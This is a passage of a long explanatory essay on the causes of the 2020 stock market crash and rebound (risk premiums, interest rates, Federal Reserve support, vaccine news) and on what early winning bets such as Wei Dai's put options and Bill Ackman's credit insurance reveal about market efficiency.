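Lower interest rates could explain only a small part of the rebound. The three-month Treasury rate averaged 1.53% from November to February and 0.14% from April to July. In the model, this fall raises the market by 0.8% to 4.5%, depending on how long investors expected low rates to last. According to the paper's conclusion, lower rates could explain at most a third of the rebound, but 4.5% is only about a sixth of the rise up to 17 April.

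Cox and colleagues infer by elimination that changes in the price of risk caused the rest of the crash and rebound, but their model uses the same variable for aversion to risk and pessimism about future payments. It therefore can't distinguish an investor who saw a one-in-five chance of a long depression in late March from one who expected a quick recovery but had become more averse to risk. A median forecast also leaves out unlikely disasters, which a price should reflect.

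Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2022, last revised January 2025), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, measure more of these inputs directly. Their method starts with the share of the index's value that comes from each year's dividend. If the dividend due in ten years makes up 2% of the index, a 10% increase in that dividend raises the index by 0.2%. If dividends from year ten onwards make up 90% of the index, a one percentage point increase in the required return for year ten alone lowers the index by about 0.9%.

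They take real interest rates (rates after expected inflation) for periods of up to 30 years from bond and inflation markets, and the risk premium for the next two years from option prices. For expected dividends, they use analysts' profit forecasts for the third year ahead, choosing forecasts made two months later because analysts are slow to update. They attribute what these inputs leave unexplained mainly to risk premiums more than two years ahead.

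By the end of March 2020, the S&P 500 was down 19.5% for the year in monthly data. Higher risk premiums alone would have lowered it by 18.2%. Lower expected dividends also reduced the index, but lower real interest rates raised it by nearly as much.

A survey of asset managers supports this result. The extra return they expected from stocks over the next ten years, compared with government bonds, rose from 2.8% to 5.0% a year during the first quarter. Vanguard's clients lowered their one-year forecasts over roughly the same period, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what these professionals believed.

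Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen find that over the rest of 2020, expected dividends recovered fully, risk premiums eased somewhat and real interest rates kept falling. They consider the fall in rates central to the market's gain of 15 to 17% over the whole year. In an earlier version of their paper, from December 2022, they attributed much of both the crash and the rebound to risk premiums.

### Why the two studies disagree

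The table compares the two studies.

| | Cox and colleagues | Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 19 February to 17 April 2020 | All of 2020, by month |
| Expected payments | Economists' output forecasts and past profit shares | Analysts' profit forecasts |
| Interest rate | Three-month rate | Real rates for up to 30 years |
| Main cause of the crash | Price of risk | Risk premiums, with a smaller part for expected dividends |
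| Main cause of the recovery | Price of risk | Expected dividends and lower real rates, with some easing of risk premiums |

The papers largely agree about the crash. They disagree about the recovery partly because of the dates, since analysts had much more time to raise their forecasts by December than by mid-April.

The result also depends on which interest rate is used. The 30-year real rate fell by 0.93 percentage points during 2020. If investors required an annual return 0.93 points lower for the next 30 years, and each year's dividend is worth 2.2% less today than the one before, as in the earlier example, the index should rise by more than 20%. The rise in Cox and colleagues' calculation is at most 4.5%.

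But a fall in bond yields doesn't always reduce the return that shareholders require. In December 2008 the 20-year real rate fell by 1.37 points, largely on news that the Federal Reserve might buy more bonds, but stock prices hardly changed. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's method counts this as a gain from lower interest rates and an almost equal loss from higher risk premiums. They think such an offset was only partial in 2020. If it was larger than they think, lower rates contributed less to the recovery than they estimate.

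Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri argue in *Why People Disagree About What Drives Stock Prices* (2026) that disputes about whether stocks are priced at their proper value result from different forecasts of long-run returns. The duration of a change in required returns matters more than its initial size. If investors require an extra 2.5 percentage points for one year, the index should fall by about 2.5%, but if they require it in every future year, the index in the earlier example should lose more than half its value. A few months of prices in 2020 cannot show whether investors had a brief or a permanent change in mind.

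### The Federal Reserve and the spending package

On the morning of 23 March the Federal Reserve (2020) promised to buy government and mortgage bonds "in the amounts needed" to keep markets working. It had earlier announced purchases of at least $700 billion. That morning it also set up two programmes to support lending to large companies, one for new bonds and loans and one for bonds already on the market. Together with other new programmes, these were to provide up to $300 billion.

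The S&P 500 still reached its low that day. It rebounded the next day, as Congress moved towards agreement on the CARES Act, the $2 trillion package for households, businesses and the unemployed. The near-term dividend futures that Gormsen and Koijen studied did not rise with the index.

Cox and colleagues measured the effect of Federal Reserve announcements on stock prices by comparing prices 10 minutes before each announcement with prices 20 minutes after it. When the market was closed, they used the previous closing price and the price 20 minutes after the next opening. The S&P 500 fell 2.1% around the announcement of 23 March. Press reports suggested that investors thought the measures were insufficient without more government spending.

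Cox and colleagues selected five other announcements about lending because prices had risen around them. Those rises add up to 8.3%. The largest, 3%, followed the news on 9 April that the Federal Reserve would provide up to $2.3 trillion in loans. Two of the five announcements, which account for more than half of the 8.3%, came before the market's low and so were not part of the rebound. The price changes around all nine announcements in their main comparison of lending measures add up to only 1.5%.

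The evidence for corporate bonds is stronger. *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk* (Gilchrist, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that the announcements of 23 March and 9 April significantly reduced the extra interest companies paid compared with the government. Nearly all of the reduction came from a smaller risk premium. Cheaper borrowing should eventually help shareholders, because they are the last to be paid when a company fails.

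By 31 July the Federal Reserve had lent only $101 billion under its crisis programmes. Cox and colleagues conclude that the Fed had made investors more willing to bear risk without doing much for the economy directly. But a promise to lend can be valuable even if few borrowers use it, just as fire insurance benefits a household in a year without a fire.

In *Whatever It Takes?*, Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025) compared the prices of options on corporate bond funds before and after the announcement of bond purchases to estimate how much support investors expected in different scenarios. If bond prices would otherwise have fallen 30%, investors expected the policy to raise them by 35% from that lower level, leaving them about 5% below where they started. If prices would have risen 10% anyway, investors expected the policy to raise them by only another 1%.

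Haddad and colleagues attribute at least half of the recovery in corporate bonds to the extra support investors expected if conditions worsened. The bonds gained between $500 billion and $1 trillion in value, although the Federal Reserve eventually bought less than $15 billion of them. The expectation of extra support is a reasonable explanation of how a small programme could have a large effect, but it doesn't directly explain the rebound in stocks, which did not react to the programme's announcement.

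### When a rescue reverses a fall

Suppose that on 23 March an index would be worth 90 with a large rescue and 60 without one, and the evidence supports a one-in-three chance of a rescue. The right price is 70. If Congress then approves the rescue, the index rises to 90, a gain of 29%. The price of 70 was still right the day before, because the index would have fallen to 60 if Congress had failed to agree.

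The fall in prices may itself have made a rescue more likely. Politicians and central bankers watch the stock market, and they might have acted more slowly if investors had counted on a rescue and kept the index near 90. Investors who forecast a disaster can therefore help to prevent it.

Still, investors could have underestimated the chance of a rescue. The Federal Reserve had intervened on a huge scale in 2008, and Congress was already negotiating before 23 March. If the evidence supported a two-in-three chance, the index should have stood at 80 and a price of 70 was too low, but the same rise to 90 would have followed.

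### Sudden news about a vaccine

On 9 November, before the New York market opened, the drug companies Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine had prevented more than 90% of infections in early results from its final trial. The companies had expected 60 to 70%, according to Meyer (2020), in *Pfizer’s blockbuster vaccine report flips the markets on their head*.

The market rose 2.8% before the opening. The Los Angeles Times' *Stocks surge on COVID-19 vaccine news, U.S. election results* (2020) reported that the S&P 500 rose as much as 3.9% during the day and closed 1.2% higher. Confirmed American cases passed 10 million the same day.

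Individual shares moved much more. The cruise operator Carnival gained 39%, while Zoom, whose video calls had replaced many meetings, lost 17%. Apple and Microsoft each fell by at least 2%, which held back the index because of their size. Joe Biden had also won enough electoral votes over the weekend to become president. Relief at a clear result may have caused some of the day's rise, but it does not explain why cruise and video-call companies moved so far in opposite directions.

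On 16 November, the S&P 500 rose another 1.2% to a record 3,626.91 after encouraging results for a second vaccine. *Dow and S&P 500 reach new highs on vaccine hopes* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reported that airlines, cinemas and banks led the gains.

Pfizer's announcement was much easier to interpret than the news of January and February. It came at a known time, experts had said what result they expected, and a more effective vaccine was plainly good for airlines. Early case counts came out a little at a time, and investors had to work out how an outbreak in Wuhan would affect the profits of an American hotel. Investors who reacted within minutes in November could still have been slow to react to the earlier evidence.

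### The stock market value of an earlier vaccine

*Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic* (Acharya, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) combines vaccine news from 2020 into a daily forecast of how long people would have to wait for a widely available vaccine. The paper gives each vaccine under development a probability of passing its next stage, adjusts these probabilities for news, and simulates the vaccines' development 50,000 times for each day. The forecast is the average time until the first vaccine succeeds.

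They then compared changes in this forecast with daily stock returns from January to October, excluding 28 days when other news had caused very large moves. A one-year reduction in the expected wait for a vaccine was associated with a rise of about 5% in the stock market. At that rate, a trial result that brought the expected date forward by five weeks would raise the market by about 0.5%. The industries that had lost most in February and March gained most from vaccine progress, as one would expect if the forecast measured what investors cared about.

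Vaccine progress can explain only part of the recovery. Between the end of April and the end of September, the expected wait for a vaccine fell from 1.29 years to 0.52, which implies a gain in stock prices of about 4%. The S&P 500 rose about 15% in those months. Superforecasters, whom a consulting firm had selected for their forecasting skill, expected a longer wait in April. Their median estimate fell from 1.90 years to 0.45, which would imply a gain of about 7% at the same rate per year of waiting.

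Acharya and colleagues also found signs that the market under-reacted at first. Only about a quarter of the 5% came on the day of the news, and the rest came the next day. When they included effects up to five days later, the total grew to 6.8%. However, some announcements may have come after the market closed, which could explain the delay, and the estimate for the second day alone is too imprecise to rule out chance.

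For Pfizer's result, they assumed that the news shortened the wait for a vaccine by a quarter of a year. The 2.8% rise before the opening implies that shortening the wait by a full year would raise stock prices by about 11%. The 1.2% gain at the close implies about 5%, in line with their main estimate. Both figures are rough because of the election result and the assumed quarter of a year.

### Dividends paid in 2020 and 2021

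Gormsen and Koijen estimated from futures prices that, by 18 March 2020, expected growth in American dividends over the next year had fallen 28 percentage points since January. S&P 500 companies had paid $58.24 per index share in 2019, according to the data site DQYDJ. If investors in January expected dividends to grow 5% a year, they expected about $61 for 2020 and $64 for 2021. Growth 28 points lower would mean a fall of 23%, to about $45 a year.

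Companies actually paid $58.28 in dividends in 2020 and $60.40 in 2021. The 2020 figure understates the damage because it includes record first-quarter payments, made before most companies had reacted to the pandemic. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) reported $82.2 billion of dividend cuts and suspensions during the year. It also reported third-quarter payments of $13.97, a yearly rate of about $56, which was still far above $45.

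Two-year dividend futures had fallen by more than 30% by 20 March 2020. If fear had raised the reward investors demanded for risk as much as in the earlier example, they expected 2021 dividends to be about 20% below the path assumed for January, or $51. Actual dividends in 2021 were about 6% below that path.

Profits recovered more strongly than dividends. In October 2021, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2021) reported record earnings, sales and profit margins. Companies remained cautious, however. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices (2022), they set a record for dividends in the last quarter of 2021 but paid out the smallest share of their quarterly earnings in more than a decade.

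The forecasts from March 2020 were therefore too low, but they may have been reasonable at the time. Suppose investors saw a 62.5% chance of dividends of $60 a year and a 37.5% chance of a long depression with dividends of $20. They would forecast $45, the probability-weighted average. Dividends of $60 would then mean that the better scenario had occurred, helped by a large rescue and an unusually effective vaccine that nobody could have counted on in March.

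The outcome is only weak evidence about such probabilities. If one analyst gave the better scenario a 62.5% chance and another gave it 95%, its occurrence favours the second analyst by a factor of about 1.5. Someone who had trusted both equally should now think there is a 60% chance that the second analyst's estimate was better.

In the 2008 financial crisis, dividends fell further than futures prices had implied, whereas investors in March 2020 were too pessimistic. These two cases give little reason to think that dividend futures are always priced too low in a panic.

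## The dispute over investors who bet on the crash early, 2020 to 2026

On 10 February 2020, nine days before the S&P 500's record close, a former programmer named Wei Dai sold about a tenth of his investments and spent the money on put options. At their peak the puts were worth roughly 50 times what he had paid, and he ended up with about ten times his stake. He had previously owned only index funds, and he used only public information. He considered the trade strong evidence against the efficient-market hypothesis, and in 2026 he was still discussing with readers how much of his success was luck.

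### Wei Dai's put options

Dai wrote regularly on LessWrong, whose members often call themselves rationalists. He expected governments to act too late, because earlier warnings about SARS, Ebola and flu had mostly not come true and officials feared overreacting. In late February he added an argument he had thought of only after buying the puts, that investors might be taking false comfort from 1918, when a worse pandemic did little harm to share prices. Wartime censors had played down that pandemic, and workers had kept going to the factories.

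One of his puts had a strike price of 3,000, more than 10% below the index's level when he bought it, and expired on 17 April. His position lost 40% of its value as stocks rose for another week, but by the end of the month it had more than doubled.

When the puts had reached eight times their purchase price, Dai inferred that investors on 10 February had put the chance of things getting so bad at less than one in eight. This reasoning is sound for risk-neutral probabilities. Suppose a put costs $1 and has a better than one-in-eight chance of reaching $8 before it expires. A trader could buy it, plan to sell at $8, and expect to get back more than she paid, so a price of $1 implies a chance of at most one in eight. By the same argument, a peak of 50 times the purchase price implies a chance of at most 2%, close to the upper limit implied by the VIX for the probability of a 30% crash within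 a month.

Dai kept only about a fifth of his paper profit. He exchanged many of the puts for others that expired later, and these became almost worthless as stocks recovered. He had been right about the spread of the disease and the damage to share prices, but he wrote that he had followed the epidemiology too closely and underestimated how quickly the government and the Federal Reserve would respond.

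Critics saw such large swings as a sign of gambling. Dai replied that he knew someone who had made the opposite mistake by selling similar puts too early. He thought both cases showed that an amateur could spot a wrong price without knowing when to sell. But keeping a put is also a bet against the market price, and Dai lost most of those later bets. His February purchase is better evidence of foresight than his trading that spring as a whole.

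He also attributed some of his gains to luck. He had lived in China and his father was born in Wuhan, so the outbreak may have seemed real to him sooner than to most Americans.

### Bill Ackman's credit insurance

Bill Ackman, who runs the New York hedge fund firm Pershing Square, made a much larger bet about two weeks later. In late February and early March he bought credit default swaps, which insure the buyer against companies failing to repay their debts. He started selling them on 12 March and had reinvested nearly all the gains by 18 March, according to Pershing Square Holdings' *Letter to Shareholders Excerpted from the 2020 Semiannual Financial Statement* (2020). In a letter to investors, Pershing Square (2020) reported that it sold the last of them on 23 March, the day of the market's low. The swaps had cost $27 million in premiums and commissions and brought in $2.6 billion.

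That is 96 times the cost, but it does not mean investors had put the chance of a crisis at about 1%. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly premium for as long as she holds it. Suppose she insures $10 billion of debt for five years at 0.5%, or $50 million a year. A month later, frightened investors are paying 1.5% for the same insurance. Her contract now saves its owner $100 million a year, so she can sell it for up to $500 million. She has paid only about $4 million in premiums, partly because she held the contract for only a month.

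She could also have lost more than the premiums if the price of insurance had fallen. Ackman considered this risk minimal because the price was already close to a record low.

Ackman's trade is weak evidence of whether stocks were too expensive on 19 February, since he bought after the outbreak in Italy had become known. It does suggest that credit markets reacted slowly in the following days, much as Cheng found for VIX futures. Ackman was also protecting investments he already owned. Financial Planning's *With coronavirus, Ackman considered liquidating portfolio* put the firm's assets at $7.3 billion, so the proceeds equaled more than a third of that.

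He timed his return to stocks well, although part of his forecast was wrong. In his March letter, he predicted that the federal government would soon shut down the whole country for about 30 days, or that effectively every state would eventually impose its own lockdown. No federal shutdown followed. He also expected government support to carry companies through a temporary shock, and the shares he bought rose as that support arrived.

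### Alexander and Meadows on when prices fell

In April 2020 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander named the stock market among the forecasters that had missed the pandemic. His essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* also points to the superforecasters, who on 20 February saw only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later. Alexander wrote that stocks peaked on 12 February, fell on 20 February as if for a "mild inconvenience", and began plummeting only in mid-March. (The Dow Jones peaked on 12 February, and the S&P 500 a week later.)

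Alexander concluded in the essay that if the best forecasters had failed, the scale of the pandemic must have been very hard to predict in mid-February. That is close to the case for gradual revelation, so the essay is not an attack on efficient markets, though it is easy to mistake for one. His complaint was that most journalists and officials waited for proof, when those who saw even a 10% chance of disaster should have told the public to prepare.

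Richard Meadows, a finance writer, objected in May to Alexander's account of the dates. He pointed out that stocks had started to fall in the last week of February, that headlines at the time blamed the virus, and that prices were near their low by mid-March. Investors had therefore reacted sooner than nearly all their critics. He thought the market might have responded correctly to the evidence all along, since health authorities had contained other recent outbreaks.

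Alexander defended his wording by noting that the index was only about 12% below its record at the end of February, and only 8% below a few days later. He added that it had fallen 7% in May 2019 over a tweet by President Trump, and that investors had forgotten about it within weeks. Meadows answered that a loss of 12.2% by 6 March was already extremely rapid by historical standards.

The figures support both of them. The fall began in February, but about two thirds of it came after 6 March. Alexander also noted that the February decline could be judged only against a correct price, which nobody knew. Investors had reacted far too little in February if the March low was right, but if the mid-May price was right, they had been nearly correct in February and overreacted in March. The index was about 15% below its record when he wrote this, compared with 12.8% on 28 February. He added that Meadows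 had turned out to be right about the efficient-market hypothesis.

Neither date settles whether prices should have fallen before 20 February. Meadows showed that investors reacted faster than most of their critics, but they may still have reacted later than the public evidence warranted.

### Yudkowsky's doubts and Sumner's small revision

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had long defended the efficient-market hypothesis. On 17 February he shared a pessimistic article about the virus. By mid-March he was wondering whether markets fail to respond efficiently to certain unusual events, and in April he wrote that nobody had explained away the markets' huge failure over COVID-19.

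But the same list of observations also contains a possible defence of the February price. Yudkowsky reasoned that stock prices reflect at least 15 years of profits and that the virus itself would damage only about two years of them, so he thought prices depended mainly on whether central banks prevented a long recession. If so, an investor who foresaw the pandemic and expected central banks to act well had little reason to sell in February.

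The economist Scott Sumner wrote on 5 February that stock prices did not seem to reflect the pandemic that experts predicted. He had no strong opinion and kept his shares. On 13 April he wrote on Econlib that he had been wrong, but that the episode should make people "only a little bit" less confident in the efficient-market hypothesis.

Sumner judges the hypothesis by whether it is useful. He thought investors were as likely to overreact to the next outbreak as to under-react. He agreed that well-informed people would sometimes see more clearly than the market, but he knew of no way to distinguish them in advance from well-informed people who were mistaken. The American in China whose warnings filled the article Yudkowsky had shared was right that a pandemic was coming, but he also wrote that only a miracle could stop the disease in China, where the authorities soon had it under control.

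This is good advice for somebody deciding whether to sell shares, but it does not settle whether prices were wrong in February 2020. They could have been wrong even if knowing that does not help anyone find the next mistake. One of Sumner's readers argued that the rationalists had no better information than anyone else, so their success challenged the efficient market hypothesis even if it did not refute it.

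Another reader compared the February market to a fair bet on a coin toss that happened to lose. But investors who saw even odds of a disaster would not have paid record prices. This defence of the market is more plausible if investors saw a small chance of disaster, but its supporters must then explain why investors thought the chance was small when experts were already predicting a pandemic.

### Did the rationalists warn first?

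Members of LessWrong later congratulated one another on foreseeing the pandemic. One critic compared the dates of the site's posts with those of other public warnings and called the story a myth.

| Date (2020) | On LessWrong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | A first, cautious post about preparing, which recommends vitamins | 37% of Americans in a poll are very concerned about the virus spreading in the US |
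| 2 February | | The New York Times reports that experts expect a pandemic |
| 25 February | A discussion of when to cancel workshops relies on CDC guidance | The CDC warns of severe disruption; San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medicine |
| 28 February | A prominent post tells readers to prepare | The S&P 500 ends the week 12.8% below its record |
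| Early March | Posts about the virus multiply | Shoppers empty the shelves in several cities |

The dates are good evidence that the site as a whole was not far ahead of the public. Even readers who saw Dai's late-February comment had little time to act on it. He wrote only that it was "maybe" not too late to bet on a fall. A contributor to *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?* sold stocks on the Thursday after the comment, bought them back on the Monday and made about 3%.

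But the dates of posts are a poor record of what people believed or did. Dai bought his puts about two weeks before he mentioned them on the site, and other rationalists wrote elsewhere. The amateur forecaster who warned in January of 50 million deaths did so on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. In *Concerning the Recent Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak*, he later called this warning the only time he had asked the public to take an impending disaster seriously. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, credited rationalist writers with persuading him that the country's policy had to change. The critic replied that this showed whom Cummings read, and that mainstream scientists were saying similar things.

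If the New York Times, many experts and much of the public were worried before the rationalists were, as the critic's evidence suggests, then the warning was widely available. That makes the rationalists' early concern less remarkable, but it also makes the record close in February harder for defenders of that price to explain.

The same disagreement came up again in a debate about whether calm financial markets are evidence that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most human mental work, is still far off. One commenter said that investors had done much worse in 2020 than the people around her, who on 6 February were already discussing what to buy for a lockdown. She would not have bet confidently on a pandemic at the end of January, but thought prices should have started to fall steadily soon afterwards. Another replied with the list of confirmed cases from *My stumble on COVID-19*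 and argued that the market had moved with rational expectations. He recalled a forecasting contest among rationalists in mid-January in which only one participant had put the chance of more than 10,000 deaths above 50%. Buying extra food also makes sense at a much lower probability of a pandemic than selling all one's shares does.

### What one successful bet proves

Suppose option prices implied a 2% chance of a crash and a trader's reasoning implied 20%, a plausible figure for Dai. In the simple prediction-market model, a trader who spends a tenth of her wealth on a bet that returns ten times the stake must put her chance of winning at 19%. If the bet returns 50 times the stake, she must put it at only 12%. A shareholder who also wanted insurance would buy at even lower probabilities.

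The crash was ten times as likely under the trader's estimate as under the market's. How far that should move an observer towards the trader's estimate depends on how likely they thought it was to be the better one before the crash. Someone who had given it a 10% chance should now give it 53%, while someone who had given it 1% should raise that only to 9%. Sumner and Dai could therefore both have reasoned correctly and still disagreed about what the crash showed.

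Failed bets are less informative. If no crash had come, the evidence would have favored the market's estimate by only 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to one. Another of Sumner's readers knew of a rationalist who had also predicted disaster during the previous three outbreaks. If the odds were similar each time, those three false alarms reduce the factor of ten to about five. Someone who warns too often can still be a better forecaster than the market, as long as she gives disaster only a 20% chance each time.

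The evidence becomes much weaker when people hear only about the winners. Suppose that 20 traders bet on 20 unrelated disasters, all at the same odds, and newspapers report only that at least one of them won. The chance of at least one win is 99% if the traders' estimates are right and 33% if the market's are, so the report is only three times as likely if the traders are right. With 100 such bets, it is only about 1.15 times as likely. Meadows made the same point with a national coin-flipping contest, in which about 10,000 Americans would call 15 flips correctly by luck.

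Dai accepted this argument and said that other people would be right to discount his trade more than he did. He knew about the bet before the crash, whereas most of them heard of it because it had won. Alexander was somewhere in between. He said he knew several of the successful investors well and would have expected them to beat the market if anyone could. If he had picked them out beforehand, their success is stronger evidence for him than for a stranger. But ten friends who bet on the 2020 crash provide little more evidence than one, because a single event decided all ten bets.

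### A record that would be persuasive

A convincing record would have to include every bet, written down before the outcome with its price and the trader's probability. If a trader made 20 such bets on separate events, again with the market putting the chance of each at 2% and the trader at 20%, four wins would favour the trader's estimates by almost 400 to one. Two wins would favour them by less than three to one, and a single win would favour the market's estimates by nearly five to one.

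The trader with one win would still be richer, because one payment of $50 more than covers twenty bets of $1. If the market's odds were exactly right, a third of such traders would make money. Profit alone is therefore a poor test of a strategy that loses often and occasionally wins a lot.

Ackman's later trading shows why it is hard to judge an investor by his record. In November 2020 he bought the same kind of credit insurance again, for a little under a third of the earlier stake, according to Chief Investment Officer. No second crash followed that winter, so he presumably lost money on it, but the gain from March would cover about 300 losses of that size. Counting how often he was right would be unfair to him because it would ignore the size of that gain, but his total profit would mostly reflect one month.

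Meadows asked for either a very large fortune or a complete record of returns, compared with an index and adjusted for risk. Dai has come closer to providing this than most of those involved. In February 2026 he estimated that his investments had grown about ninefold in six years. The puts account for the first doubling, which fits his other figures, since a tenth of his portfolio had grown tenfold. The remaining growth was about 4.5-fold, compared with about 2.3-fold for an investment in the S&P 500.

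That is a return of roughly 28% a year against 15%. If his yearly results typically differed from the index by 30 percentage points, luck would produce a gap this large fairly often over six years. He would need about 18 years at the same pace to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, or fewer if his results were less volatile. Dai could not say how much his results actually differed from the index each year. He considered reconstructing his returns from more than 1,000 monthly account statements, but gave up after finding a 20% drop in one account that neither he nor two AI systems could explain.

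One supporter trusted the put trade more because Dai had done similarly well with cryptocurrency and a domain name. But Dai later said that he had missed the chance to mine Bitcoin when it first appeared and had not sold the domain name at its peak price of $500,000.

Some rationalists drew a broader lesson. *The EMH is False* argues that those who tried to invest by careful reasoning "often traded extremely lucratively" and that the others had been too modest. To test this claim, someone would have to list the rationalists who traded before the results were known and include those who lost. Cheng's rule for VIX futures is easier to check because anyone can apply it to every month since 2004, including the months in which it lost money.
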